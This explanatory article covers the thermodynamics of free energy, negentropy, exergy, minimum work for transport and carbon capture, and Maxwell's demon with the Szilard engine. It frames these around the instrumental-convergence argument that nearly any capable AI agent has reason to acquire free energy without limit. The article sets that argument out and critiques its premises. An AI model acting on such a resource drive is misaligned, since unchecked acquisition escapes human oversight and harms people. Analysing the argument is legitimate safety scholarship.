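# Free energy and negentropy as the resource every goal needs

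## Free energy, negentropy and the argument that every goal uses them up

In thermodynamics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that a machine can turn into work, given surroundings at a certain temperature. Negentropy is a related quantity that measures how much less disordered a system is than it could be with the same energy. The total stock of either shrinks whenever something happens at finite speed, although total energy stays the same. Several writers on artificial intelligence and the far future argue that because every goal takes free energy to achieve, almost any capable agent has reason to gather as much free energy as it can, whatever it ultimately wants.

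### Energy, entropy and temperature

A system has energy from its motion, its height above the ground, its chemical bonds, its warmth and much else. Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy can move between bodies and change form, but the total never changes. Physicists call the transfer work when it is orderly, as with a falling weight that turns a shaft, and heat when it happens through the random jostling of molecules. If someone does work W on a system while heat Q flows into it, the system's energy U rises by W + Q.

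Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, given what an observer knows of it. The gauges on a tank of gas show its pressure and temperature, and an astronomical number of arrangements of the molecules would give the same readings. If each possible state x has probability p(x), the entropy is

S = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

the formula that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to measure the uncertainty in a message. Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, sets out the units. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; nats multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, give the entropy of the physics textbooks. A system that could equally well be in either of two states has an entropy of one bit. One bit is therefore k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin.

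A body at temperature T that absorbs a small amount of heat Q gains entropy Q/T, so a joule of heat adds more entropy to a cold body than to a hot one. If one joule flows from a body at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin, the hot body loses 0.0025 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 0.0033, so the total rises. The second law of thermodynamics is that the combined entropy of a system and its surroundings never falls. It rules out the reverse flow, which would lower the total. The increase in total entropy during a process is called entropy production.

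Entropy here depends on what an observer knows. If somebody could follow every molecule exactly, Shannon's formula would always give the same number, because the microscopic equations of motion neither create nor destroy uncertainty. Parrondo attributes the increase in entropy to a realistic observer losing track of the correlations that build up between a system and its surroundings, and of every detail of the surroundings except their average energy. In principle the lost detail still exists, spread over some 10²³ molecules.

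### Why free energy runs out and energy does not

In a room where everything is at 20 °C, a one-kilogram weight sits on a shelf one metre above the floor. On its way down, the weight can drive a clock or a small generator and deliver 9.8 joules of work. The room's 50 cubic metres of air hold more than twelve million joules of molecular motion, but no engine in the room can get any work out of that, because there is nothing colder for the heat to flow into. If the weight simply drops, the 9.8 joules slightly warm the floor and the air, and the room contains as much energy as before. Its entropy, however, has gone up by 9.8/293, or 0.033 joules per kelvin, which is about 3.5 × 10²¹ bits. Lifting the weight back onto the shelf takes work from some other source.

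The formula for free energy, F = U − TS, expresses the difference between the weight and the air. Egan (2010), in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life*, derives it by imagining an engine that consumes a fuel with energy U and entropy S. The fuel is a reservoir, a finite store that the agent controls and can use up. The engine releases its exhaust into a bath, a body so large, like the atmosphere or the night sky, that nothing the agent does can change its temperature T. The engine cannot deliver all of U as work, because work carries no entropy and the fuel's entropy has to go somewhere. The least wasteful way to get rid of that entropy is as heat, and moving an entropy S into a bath at temperature T takes TS of heat. That leaves U − TS for work, which is larger when the bath is colder.

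Only differences in F have physical meaning, because the zero from which one counts energy is a matter of convention. Parrondo combines the two laws into a statement about such differences. For a system in contact with a single bath,

W − ΔF = T ΔS_tot ≥ 0,

where W is the work that someone puts in, ΔF the rise in the system's free energy and ΔS_tot the entropy production. Raising a system's free energy by ten joules thus costs at least ten joules of work, and any work beyond that is lost. In the other direction, a system can deliver at most as much work as the free energy it gives up. A crane that lifts a weight transfers free energy from its fuel to the weight, where it remains available. What the crane uses up, in the strict sense, is T times the entropy production, and no later step can recover it.

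A thermodynamically reversible process is an ideal one that produces no entropy. Heat flows at a noticeable rate only across a temperature difference, and objects moving through air or over each other experience friction, so any process that finishes in a finite time produces some entropy.

### Out of equilibrium

The older thermodynamics defined entropy and free energy for systems at equilibrium, the settled state in which nothing further happens of its own accord. A charged battery is not in that state, nor is a living cell or a computer memory with a file in it. Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, keep the formula F = U − TS for such systems and put Shannon's entropy, computed from the actual probabilities, in the place of S. They then show that the free energy of any state exceeds that of the equilibrium state at the same temperature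 by

F − F_eq = kT Σ p ln(p/p_eq).

The sum, called the relative entropy, measures how far the actual probabilities p are from the equilibrium probabilities p_eq. It is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. *Recovery of the second law in fully quantum thermodynamics* (2025) states the same relation for quantum systems and adds that this free energy cannot increase in a process that uses only the bath.

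Esposito and Van den Broeck illustrate the formula with a box of gas. A wall confines N molecules to the left half and is then removed. At that instant the gas is out of equilibrium by N ln 2 nats, or one bit per molecule, because each molecule is known to be on the left when it could be on either side. If the gas spreads freely through the box, it does no work and those bits turn into entropy production. If instead the gas pushes the wall slowly to the right, with the box held at the temperature of the bath, it does NkT ln 2 of work. For a mole of gas at room temperature, that is about 1,700 joules.

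The energy of the gas is the same at the start and the end, so all 1,700 joules come out of the bath as heat. The gas contributes only its low entropy. With the weight, the work came from the weight's own energy. Both count as stores of free energy, which is why free energy has two terms.

### Negentropy and exergy

Negentropy isolates what the gas contributed. It is the gap between the greatest entropy a system could have at its present energy and the entropy it actually has:

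J = S_max(U) − S.

The gas in the left half of the box has a negentropy of N bits, and with a bath at temperature T each bit can yield up to kT ln 2 of work. The definition of J doesn't involve a bath, so J is a convenient measure for people who think about very long times, over which the temperature of the surroundings will change. Sandberg (2014), in a mailing-list message titled *for the fermi paradox fans*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson as saying that energy is conserved and so never really used up, that free energy is what is limited, and that negentropy is the way to measure the supply.

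Exergy, a term from engineering, is the greatest amount of work obtainable from a system as it comes into equilibrium with a specified environment. For a sealed system in an environment at temperature T₀ and pressure P₀ it equals

(U − U₀) + P₀(V − V₀) − T₀(S − S₀),

where the zeros mark the values the system will have once it has settled. If the volume V stays fixed, this is simply F − F_eq with the environment as the bath.

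A kilogram of iron at a uniform 100 °C shows how negentropy and exergy differ. On its own, the iron is at equilibrium and its entropy is as great as its energy allows, so its negentropy is zero. But in a room at 20 °C it has exergy. It gives up roughly 36,000 joules of heat as it cools, and a perfect engine could turn about 4,200 of them into work. In an oven at 100 °C it has no exergy. The two measures agree if the room is counted as part of the system, because the exergy of an object equals T₀ times the negentropy of the object and its environment together. Writers therefore need to specify what the system includes when they call negentropy a resource, and which bath is available when they call free energy one.

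The notion of "negative entropy" comes from biology. Schrödinger (1944) wrote in *What Is Life?* that an organism feeds on negative entropy, meaning that it stays alive by getting rid of the entropy it unavoidably produces. When other physicists objected, he replied in a later note that he would have discussed free energy if he had been writing only for them, but that the term sounded too much like plain energy to a general reader. The preprint *Erwin Schrödinger and Negative Entropy* supports the physicists' objection and proposes replacing the metaphor with one based on free energy. Léon Brillouin, a French physicist, shortened the phrase to "negentropy" and in the 1950s tied it to information, arguing that each bit an observer obtains uses up at least k ln 2 of negentropy.

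Schrödinger credited the underlying idea to Ludwig Boltzmann. In an 1886 passage that Egan reprints, Boltzmann wrote that living things compete for what becomes available as energy passes "from the hot sun to the cold earth", rather than for raw materials or energy, both of which are plentiful.

### What the Earth gets from the Sun

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, a figure that *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics* (2009) takes from a calculation by Daniel Styer. The planet radiates almost exactly the same power back into space, so it gains almost no net energy from the Sun.

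The difference lies in the temperatures. Kleidon (2020), in *Understanding the Earth as a whole system*, follows the energy from the surface of the Sun, at about 5,800 kelvin, to its departure from the Earth as infrared radiation at about 255 kelvin. The average energy of a photon, the smallest unit of light, is proportional to the temperature of the body that emits it. To return the same energy the Earth must send out many more photons than it receives, about 22 for each one by Kleidon's count. Carroll (2009), in *Evolution and the Second Law*, rounds the number to twenty and notes that the entropy goes up by the same factor. Dividing power by temperature gives the scale: some 2 × 10¹³ joules per kelvin of entropy arrive each second and about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ leave. (The exact formula for radiation raises both figures by a third, which leaves their ratio alone.)

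Processes on the Earth produce the difference, and most of them do nothing useful on the way. Sunlight that strikes bare rock warms it, the rock glows in the infrared, and the free energy is gone. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) names three ways of capturing some of it first: heat engines such as the one that drives the winds, photosynthesis, and solar panels. The first two capture little. Kleidon puts the share of incoming sunlight that becomes atmospheric motion at under 1 per cent, and the efficiency of photosynthesis at under 3 per cent even in well-watered, fertilised crops. (He uses "free energy" for energy that carries no entropy at all, like that of the wind, which is narrower than U − TS.)

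Even so, the supply is enormous compared with what life needs. Carroll estimates that putting all the molecules in Earth's living things into one exactly specified arrangement, starting from complete disorder, would require removing at most 10⁴⁴ k of entropy. He also estimates that the Earth produces that much entropy in about a year by converting sunlight into infrared.

### From physics to an argument about goals

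An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. The thermodynamic argument offers a physical reason why free energy and negentropy should rank first among those things.

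- **Premise 1.** Achieving any goal uses up free energy.
- **Premise 2.** Free energy in any form converts into what any goal needs.
- **Premise 3.** Nearly every goal is better achieved, or more surely achieved, with more free energy.
- **Conclusion.** Nearly every capable agent has reason to acquire free energy without limit.

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Its processors have to be run, cooled and repaired, all of which produces entropy (premise 1). Sunlight, coal, uranium and falling water can each power the processors, so it does not matter which of them the machine gets (premise 2). With a larger supply it can compute more digits or recheck the ones it has (premise 3). None of this is specific to pi, so a machine that counted grains of sand would have the same needs and, on this reasoning, the same interest in power stations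 and eventually in stars.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about physics. Premise 3 is about goals and the agents that have them, and it is the step from needing some free energy to wanting more. "Without limit" means that an agent still has a reason to acquire more no matter how much it already has. "Has reason to" is weaker than "will" because an agent may have a reason to acquire something and a better reason to leave it alone.

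This form of the argument combines ideas from different authors. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources unless their designers counteracted the tendency. Bostrom, who builds on Omohundro, holds that with mature technology, matter "and other forms of free energy" could serve almost any goal. Anders Sandberg and colleagues have applied free-energy accounting to whole civilisations, which they hypothesise might save their supply until the universe is colder.

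## The cost of moving, sorting and building things

Premise 1 is that achieving any goal uses up free energy. For physical tasks, the relation W − ΔF = T ΔS_tot splits the work W into two parts. One part, ΔF, is the difference in free energy between the finished state and the starting one, and it depends only on what the agent wants done. It is zero for moving a crate across a level floor, positive for separating a mixture, and negative for letting iron rust. The other part, T ΔS_tot, is waste, which depends on how fast the agent works and how good its equipment is.

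### Moving things on the level

A one-tonne car at 100 kilometres per hour has about 390,000 joules of kinetic energy. An ideal brake would return all of it to the battery when the car stops, so a trip on a level road would use only the energy lost to friction. This loss has no fixed minimum, because the friction on a body moving slowly through a fluid decreases as it slows further.

A bead in water makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose that an experimenter uses a focused laser beam to drag a bead of radius a = 0.5 micrometres over a distance L of one micrometre. The water resists with a force γv, where v is the speed and γ = 6πηa, with η the viscosity of water. At 20 °C, γ is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ kilograms per second. If the trip takes a time τ at constant speed, the force is γL/τ, and the work over the whole distance is

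γL²/τ.

For a one-second trip, the work comes to 9.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 2.3 kT, where kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's thermal jostling. A ten-second trip takes 0.23 kT. The work never reaches zero in a finite time, but the experimenter can make it as small as she likes by making the trip slower.

*Optimal finite-time processes in stochastic thermodynamics* shows that moving a laser trap takes the least work when its centre jumps a little at the start and again at the end. With a typical trap and a one-second trip, the jumps save well under 1 per cent of the work needed at constant speed. *Finite-time minimum-work protocols for underdamped traps driven by active forces* (2026) shows that the least average work is independent of the trapped particle's mass, even for a particle that propels itself.

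### Why slow is cheap

The same rule covers much more than beads. Sivak and Crooks (2012), in *Thermodynamic metrics and optimal paths*, consider any system in a heat bath that someone controls through a few settings, such as the position of a piston. If the settings change slowly, the system lags slightly behind them and pushes back with an extra force proportional to the speed of the change. Power is force times speed, so wasted power grows as the square of the speed. Halving the speed cuts wasted power to a quarter but doubles the time, so the total waste halves.

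The general result is

W_ex ≥ 𝓛²/τ,

where W_ex is the work beyond what an infinitely slow version would take, and 𝓛 is the thermodynamic length of the path from the starting state to the final one. *Measuring thermodynamic length* (2007) describes such a length as the number of natural fluctuations along the path. Sivak and Crooks also take account of how long the system needs to settle after a disturbance. A bead in a fairly ordinary trap jitters by about 20 nanometres and settles in about a millisecond. One micrometre is then 50 jitters long, and 50² times a thousandth of the one-second trip gives about 2.5 kT, which agrees with the earlier figure apart from rounding. The cheapest schedule wastes power at a constant rate, so it goes slowly through the stretches where the system is sluggish.

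The formula applies to slow processes. According to *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025), it becomes exact as the duration grows. It does not bound the work of an arbitrarily fast process, according to *Finite-resolution exhaustive traversal of thermodynamic state spaces has divergent thermodynamic length* (2026). Everyday machines can also deviate from it. Friction between dry solids barely depends on speed, so going slower saves little. In turbulent air, drag grows as the square of the speed, so slowing down saves more than the formula suggests. But resetting a computer memory does follow the 1/τ rule when it is done slowly enough.

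Some dissipation may remain however slowly a process runs. The calculations so far assume that something outside the system moves the controls without using free energy. *A dissipation bound for thermodynamic control* (2015) treats the controls as physical objects that move forward rather than backward only because they produce entropy, and derives a minimum dissipation that does not depend on how long the process takes. Because this minimum grows only as the square root of the system's size, it could matter for molecular machines but hardly for a crane. The paper leaves open whether it meaningfully constrains real organisms.

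### Separating carbon dioxide from air

Sorting has a minimum that no amount of patience removes. Imagine a cylinder with a membrane that only carbon dioxide can cross. The gas drifts in until its pressure matches its share of the outside air, 420 parts per million. Someone then seals the membrane and pushes the piston in slowly, at constant temperature, until the carbon dioxide reaches atmospheric pressure. The gas now occupies 1/2,381 of its former volume. The work per mole is

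RT ln(1/x),

where x is the starting fraction and R is Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the number of molecules in a mole. At 20 °C this is about 19 kilojoules per mole, or 0.43 gigajoules per tonne. It is the expanding gas in the box run backwards: each molecule's possible locations shrink by a factor of 2,381, which removes 11.2 bits of entropy at kT ln 2 apiece.

The formula gives the minimum energy per mole needed to take a little carbon dioxide out of a lot of air. This minimum rises as the air becomes depleted. Long-Innes and Struchtrup (2022), in *Thermodynamic loss analysis of a liquid-sorbent direct air carbon capture plant*, calculate 20.5 kilojoules per mole for removing about three quarters of the carbon dioxide from air that starts at 391 parts per million. For the exhaust of a coal-fired power station, which is some 380 times more concentrated, they give 5.9 kilojoules per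 mole. The two figures differ by a factor of only 3.5 because the minimum depends on the logarithm of the concentration.

Real plants use far more energy than the minimum. Long-Innes and Struchtrup analyse a design by the Canadian company Carbon Engineering for capturing about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, using the company's simulation data rather than measurements from a running plant. Air flows over a potassium hydroxide solution, which binds the carbon dioxide. The plant transfers it to pellets of calcium carbonate, then heats the pellets in a kiln until they release it as nearly pure gas. A perfect plant would need 14.5 megawatts to separate the gas and another 6.7 to compress it for a pipeline. The design takes in natural gas with a work potential of 273 megawatts, about thirteen times that total.

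Only 3.7 per cent of the losses come from the fans, even though the plant has to move more than 2,500 moles of air for each mole of carbon dioxide the air contains. Most of the losses come from the chemistry and the heating. Potassium hydroxide binds carbon dioxide so strongly that the reaction gives off a lot of heat, at a temperature too low for the plant to use. The kiln then has to supply that energy again at a high temperature. Chemical losses of this kind outside the kiln, together with some smaller items, account for 39 per cent of the losses. The kiln accounts for 25 per cent and the gas turbine for 16 per cent.

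Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating widespread adoption of direct air capture based on system perspective*, describe high energy use and low exergy efficiency as the fundamental challenge for air capture in general. Long-Innes and Struchtrup calculate that removing ten billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would take 58 per cent of the world's 2019 natural gas production with the existing design, and about 5 per cent with a perfect one.

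The minimum energy needed to sort larger objects is negligible. Putting a thoroughly shuffled pack of 52 cards in order removes 226 bits of entropy, which takes at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature. Lifting one card by a millimetre takes about 30 trillion times as much energy. The thermodynamic minimum is substantial only when the things being sorted are molecules, because only then are there some 10²³ of them.

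The minimum work needed to separate carbon dioxide from air is stored, like the minimum work needed to lift a weight with a crane. An ideal machine could recover the 19 kilojoules per mole by letting the carbon dioxide mix slowly back into the air.

### Goals that run downhill

Some end states have less free energy than the starting point. When a kilogram of iron rusts completely, it releases about 6.6 million joules of free energy, based on the standard chemical values for iron oxide. An agent that wanted a pile of rust would need iron, damp air and time, but would not have to supply any free energy. If it let the iron rust inside a battery, it could gain free energy. Turning the rust back into iron would take at least as much free energy as the rusting released.

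Burning a forest, dissolving salt in the sea and letting a cliff collapse are also downhill processes. Some need a push to start, such as a lit match, but the push takes little energy compared with the free energy the process then uses up. All of them use up free energy, so premise 1 is still literally true. But that free energy comes from the thing the agent wants to change, so the agent may not need to gather any from elsewhere. Premise 1 supports the rest of the argument only if it means that goals require free energy from an outside source, and downhill goals are exceptions to that.

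### How much heat a bacterium must give off

Living things sort and build at the same time, and they do it in a hurry. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, looked for the least heat that a bacterium must release in order to make a copy of itself. His starting point is a general relation between entropy production and irreversibility: the less likely a process is to run backwards, the more entropy it has to produce when it runs forwards. For something that copies itself at a rate g and falls back into its raw materials at a rate δ, he obtained

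ΔS_tot ≥ ln(g/δ),

with the entropy in nats. On this formula, a copier that grows quickly and rarely falls apart must produce more entropy than one that is slow or fragile.

For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the reverse process would be a cell turning back into the broth and oxygen it grew from. Nobody can observe that, so England replaced it with an event he assumed to be more likely, in which all 1.6 billion of the cell's peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, break by themselves. A bond lasts about 600 years in water, and the cell divides every 20 minutes. From these numbers he calculated a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond. The measured heat is 220 kT per bond, "less than six times" the minimum. He estimated that arranging the molecules accounts for no more than 10 kT per bond, so most of the minimum comes from the irreversibility of the process. In the preprint, *Statistical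 Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he had estimated the chance of disintegration differently and found the measured heat to be within a factor of three of the minimum.

*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) identifies a more serious weakness in the calculation than that sensitivity. The formula needs the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the materials it came from, but real cells die and decay into other substances, at a rate that has no fixed relation to the heat of copying. A replicator also cannot both multiply and revert to its raw materials at constant rates per individual. If an existing copy speeds up the making of new ones, it must speed up the reverse process by the same factor, so the main way for a copy to revert also requires a second copy to be present.

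England assumed that exact reversion is slower than ordinary decay. Kolchinsky gives a counterexample from England's other test case, a self-copying RNA molecule. England used a decay time of about four years, but with enough pyrophosphate present, a by-product of copying, RNA can revert at about one link per minute. For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula. The minimum drops to 7.6 kT for the whole bacterium, less than a cell releases by splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP.

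So the factor of six is not a reliable measure of how efficient bacteria are. It depends on whether a cell is less likely to turn back into its food than to lose every peptide bond, and Kolchinsky doubts that intuition is reliable for events so improbable. The relation between irreversibility and entropy production is better supported. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (Ruelle, 2015) also derives it, from different assumptions, and Kolchinsky uses it himself. Copying a cell produces entropy, but nobody has shown that the minimum is close to the amount bacteria produce.

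### Goal, haste and machinery

The goal determines ΔF, which is zero for the bead, 19 kilojoules per mole for the carbon dioxide, and negative for the rust. Finishing in a limited time takes extra work, such as the bead's 2.3 kT, and this extra work shrinks as the agent takes longer. Inefficient equipment usually adds far more than either. For example, a ten-milliwatt laser emits a hundredth of a joule during the bead's one-second trip, about 10¹⁸ times the work done against the water.

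In an air-capture plant, it is harder to separate the energy lost to speed from the energy lost to the machinery. A weaker base than potassium hydroxide would need less energy to release the carbon dioxide, but the plant would need a much larger surface for the air to flow over and more fan power. Some of the chemical loss therefore comes from making the plant compact and fast. Better engineering could reduce much of the rest, but the plant would still need the 21 megawatts for separation and compression.

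Premise 1 is therefore true of anything that finishes in a finite time, but it gives little indication of how much free energy a goal needs. An agent willing to wait can move things using a tiny amount, and most of what people and machines now use for this goes to speed and imperfect equipment. These minimums also cover only making a thing, and maintaining it may take more free energy than making it.

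## Maxwell's demon and the Szilard engine: information as fuel

Sorting molecules takes work, at least kT ln 2 for each bit of entropy that leaves the gas. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell described a way of sorting them that seemed to take none. If it worked, an agent could turn the warmth of its surroundings into work indefinitely. Achieving a goal would still use up free energy, but the agent would have no reason to acquire any. Physicists took more than a century to agree on what prevents this, and most now think the obstacle lies in the sorter's memory.

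### Maxwell's sorter

Maxwell set out the idea in a letter to Peter Guthrie Tait and published it four years later in his *Theory of Heat*. Two chambers hold gas at the same temperature, and the wall between them has a small frictionless door. A tiny being watches the molecules and opens the door to let fast ones into the first chamber and slow ones into the second. The first chamber warms up and the second cools down, so an engine could run on the temperature difference. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) quotes Maxwell's description of his purpose, "picking a hole" in the second law, and credits Lord Kelvin with calling the being a demon. Maxwell did not think the law was false, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, he had realised that if heat is the motion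 of atoms, the law can hold only statistically.

A demon that can tell only which way a molecule is heading, not its speed, could also make work possible. If it lets molecules through from left to right but not back, pressure builds up on the right. If a heat bath keeps both chambers at the same temperature, the compressed gas can then push a piston and turn the bath's heat into work.

No simple mechanism can take the demon's place. The Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a trapdoor so light that a molecule could knock it open. Such a door keeps no record of where the molecules are, and its own thermal motion would make it jitter, letting molecules through in both directions.

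### One molecule and one bit

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box of volume V, in contact with a heat bath at temperature T. His engine has a four-step cycle.

1. The demon slides a thin wall into the middle of the box. The molecule is now on the left or the right, with equal probability.
2. The demon measures which side the molecule is on and records the answer, which is one bit.
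3. The demon attaches a weight to the wall, so that the wall will lift the weight as it moves away from the molecule. The wall has become a piston.
4. The molecule strikes the wall again and again and pushes it slowly to the far end of the box. The demon then removes the wall, and the molecule once more has the whole box to itself.

The work follows from the ordinary gas law. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, which falls by half as v grows from V/2 to V. The demon keeps lightening the load to match, so that the expansion stays slow and wastes nothing. The total work is

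W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, all of which the bath supplies as heat.

This is the box of gas from the discussion of free energy, with N equal to one, except that nobody had to compress the gas first. The demon found out which half the molecule was in, and knowing this replaced the compression. A demon that skipped the measurement would attach the weight to the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average.

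The demon needs the measurement as well as the wall. Until it looks, the molecule could be on either side, so its entropy is one bit higher than that of a molecule known to be on the left, and the demon can't tell which side the weight should go on. In a quantum treatment, sliding in the wall takes some work, because squeezing a quantum particle raises its energy. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues show that the expansion returns that work, so the whole cycle still yields kT ln 2. They also answer the worry that one molecule is too few for thermodynamics by showing that many such engines linked together would even out the fluctuations.

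### Who pays for the bit

Szilard attributed the missing entropy to step 2. He assumed that any measurement produces entropy, and argued that the amount is at least as much as the engine gains. According to Earman and Norton (1998), he took for granted that the demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, and inferred that its handling of information must produce enough entropy to preserve the law. He did not settle which part of that handling produces it.

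In the 1950s Léon Brillouin, and independently Dennis Gabor, argued that a demon must dissipate energy to see a molecule. A box at a uniform temperature is full of thermal radiation, so a demon inside it cannot distinguish a molecule from the background. It needs a lamp hotter than the box to produce photons that stand out. Absorbing such a photon dissipates an energy of the order of kT, which is enough to cancel the demon's gain. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues find the argument circular, because the law that describes the background radiation rests on the second law. The argument also covers only demons that use light.

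Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, argued that the only step where the demon has to dissipate heat is erasing its memory, which Szilard's cycle leaves out. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) summarises his result as showing that a demon can in principle acquire and store information reversibly. A measurement is a kind of copying. The memory starts at 0, stays at 0 if the molecule is on the left, and flips to 1 if the molecule is on the right. The molecule and the memory together have two possible states before the copying (left with 0, right with 0) and two afterwards (left with 0, right with 1). Because the number of possible states has not changed, the copying does not have to release any entropy into the surroundings.

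After the expansion, however, the molecule could be anywhere while the memory still holds a 0 or a 1. The bit no longer describes anything. Before the next cycle the demon has to set it back to 0 without knowing what it holds, and this lowers the memory's entropy by one bit. *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) follows the cycle through recording, expansion and erasure, and finds no net work. The accounts in bits look like this:

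| After this step | Molecule and memory together | Change in the bath | Work gained so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall inserted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Side recorded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expansion | 2 | −1 | kT ln 2 |
| Memory reset | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two entropy columns always sum to one bit, so an ideal cycle is thermodynamically reversible. The expansion moves one bit of entropy from the bath into the memory, and the reset moves it back, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work. Most physicists accept that minimum, although some philosophers of physics, including Earman and Norton, argue that its proof is circular. Bub (2002) defends Bennett's position against them in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*.

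### A tape of zeros

De Oliveira Junior and colleagues mention that the demon's memory can be replaced instead of reset. Suppose the demon has a long tape with a 0 in every cell, and that a cell has the same energy whether it holds a 0 or a 1. In the first cycle, the demon records the molecule's side in the first cell, collects kT ln 2 of work, and winds the tape on to the next cell. It uses a new cell for each cycle. After N cycles, the demon has collected NkT ln 2 of work without resetting any cells, and the N used cells hold random zeros and ones. The engine stops when the tape runs out.

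The blank tape is a fuel. It has the same energy as a random tape, so it contributes only its low entropy, as the gas in the left half of the box did. N blank cells have N bits of negentropy, which the engine uses up.

Blank memory is a very weak fuel. A blank one-terabyte drive has 8 × 10¹² bits, from which a perfect engine at 300 kelvin could extract 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. That would lift a coarse grain of sand, weighing a milligram, by about two millimetres. Lifting a kilogram by a metre would take more than 400 million such drives.

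A tape holding the binary digits of pi would work as well as one holding zeros if the demon knew what the digits were, because it could undo the pattern step by step and turn the tape blank. A partly random tape has an intermediate value. If each cell independently holds a 1 with probability one tenth, the entropy is 0.47 bits per cell, so a long tape can be compressed until 53 per cent of its cells are blank, and only those blank cells can serve as fuel.

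Work can also be converted back into blank memory. An agent with a charged battery and a used tape can use kT ln 2 of work per cell to blank the tape, then run the engine later to get the work back. At a fixed temperature and with ideal equipment, blank memory and work are interchangeable at a known rate. This lends a little support to premise 2, the claim that free energy in any form converts into what any goal needs. The rate is proportional to the temperature of the heat bath, so the same tape yields twice as much work at 600 kelvin as at 300.

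### How much a poor measurement is worth

Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose the demon's detector is wrong one time in ten and reads "left". If the demon let the wall travel to the far right and the molecule was actually on the right, the wall would have to squeeze the molecule into no space, which would take unlimited work. The best plan is to stop the wall when the left part fills nine tenths of the box. If the reading was right, the demon gains kT ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 kT, of work. If it was wrong, the demon must do kT ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 kT, of work. On average the demon gains 0.37 kT, a little over half of what a perfect detector would allow.

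The general rule involves mutual information, the amount by which a reading reduces the observer's uncertainty about the thing it measures. Before the measurement, the demon lacks one bit of information about which side the molecule is on. After a reading that is right nine times in ten, it still lacks 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. A reading unrelated to the molecule has zero mutual information, however many digits it has. The mutual information of an error-free reading equals the entropy of its possible outcomes.

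Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, proved that this quantity sets the limit. For a system in contact with a single bath, which starts and ends at equilibrium and on which someone makes a measurement and then acts on the result,

W_ext ≤ −ΔF + kT I,

where W_ext is the work extracted, −ΔF the drop in the system's free energy, and I the mutual information in nats. Without a measurement I is zero, and the formula reduces to the ordinary rule that a system delivers at most the free energy it gives up. Szilard's engine ends where it began, so ΔF is zero, and with I equal to ln 2 it reaches the limit exactly. So does the cautious demon with the faulty detector. The condition for reaching it is that the final state be the same whatever the reading was, which means that the demon has used everything it learned.

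The bound accounts only for the information, not for how the demon obtained it or the state of its memory afterwards. Sagawa and Ueda derived it for unitary feedback, which is fully reversible at the quantum level. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) questions several assumptions in their analysis of feedback and erasure, calls one of them physically unrealistic, and derives work inequalities for more general processes.

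### Does information beat Carnot's limit?

An ordinary heat engine that runs between a hot bath at T_H and a cold one at T_L can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_L/T_H of the heat it takes in into work. This is Carnot's limit, and between 400 and 300 kelvin it is 25 per cent. For an engine that also uses a measurement, Sagawa and Ueda obtained

W_ext ≤ (1 − T_L/T_H) Q_H + kT_L I,

where Q_H is the heat from the hot bath. An engine that takes in 8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 400 kelvin would ordinarily deliver 2 × 10⁻²¹ at most. With one bit of information the limit rises by kT_L ln 2 to 4.87 × 10⁻²¹, an efficiency of 61 per cent.

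A feature article in *Physics Today* presented a formula of this kind as modern theory. In *Demon in the details*, the physicist Dmitri Averin (2016) objected that readers might conclude that an extension of the second law now allows engines to exceed the Carnot efficiency. Under the formula, the engine returns to its initial state but the system as a whole does not, because the detector still holds its record. A heat engine has to complete a cycle, and optimal erasure of the record cancels everything the measurement gained. In the example, resetting the bit at 300 kelvin takes 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules and brings the efficiency back to 25 per cent.

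Sagawa and Ueda had already argued that the energy the controller needs to process information prevents a violation of the second law. The physics is not in dispute. An agent with a stock of blank memory can exceed the Carnot limit until the stock runs out, much as a hybrid car with a charged battery can exceed what its petrol engine could do alone.

An agent that tries to exploit the two temperatures is still bound by Carnot's limit. It can blank a cell at 300 kelvin using 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, then use that cell to extract 3.83 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 400 kelvin. The net gain is 25 per cent of the heat that the engine drew from the hot bath, which is Carnot's limit for these temperatures.

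### Demons in the laboratory

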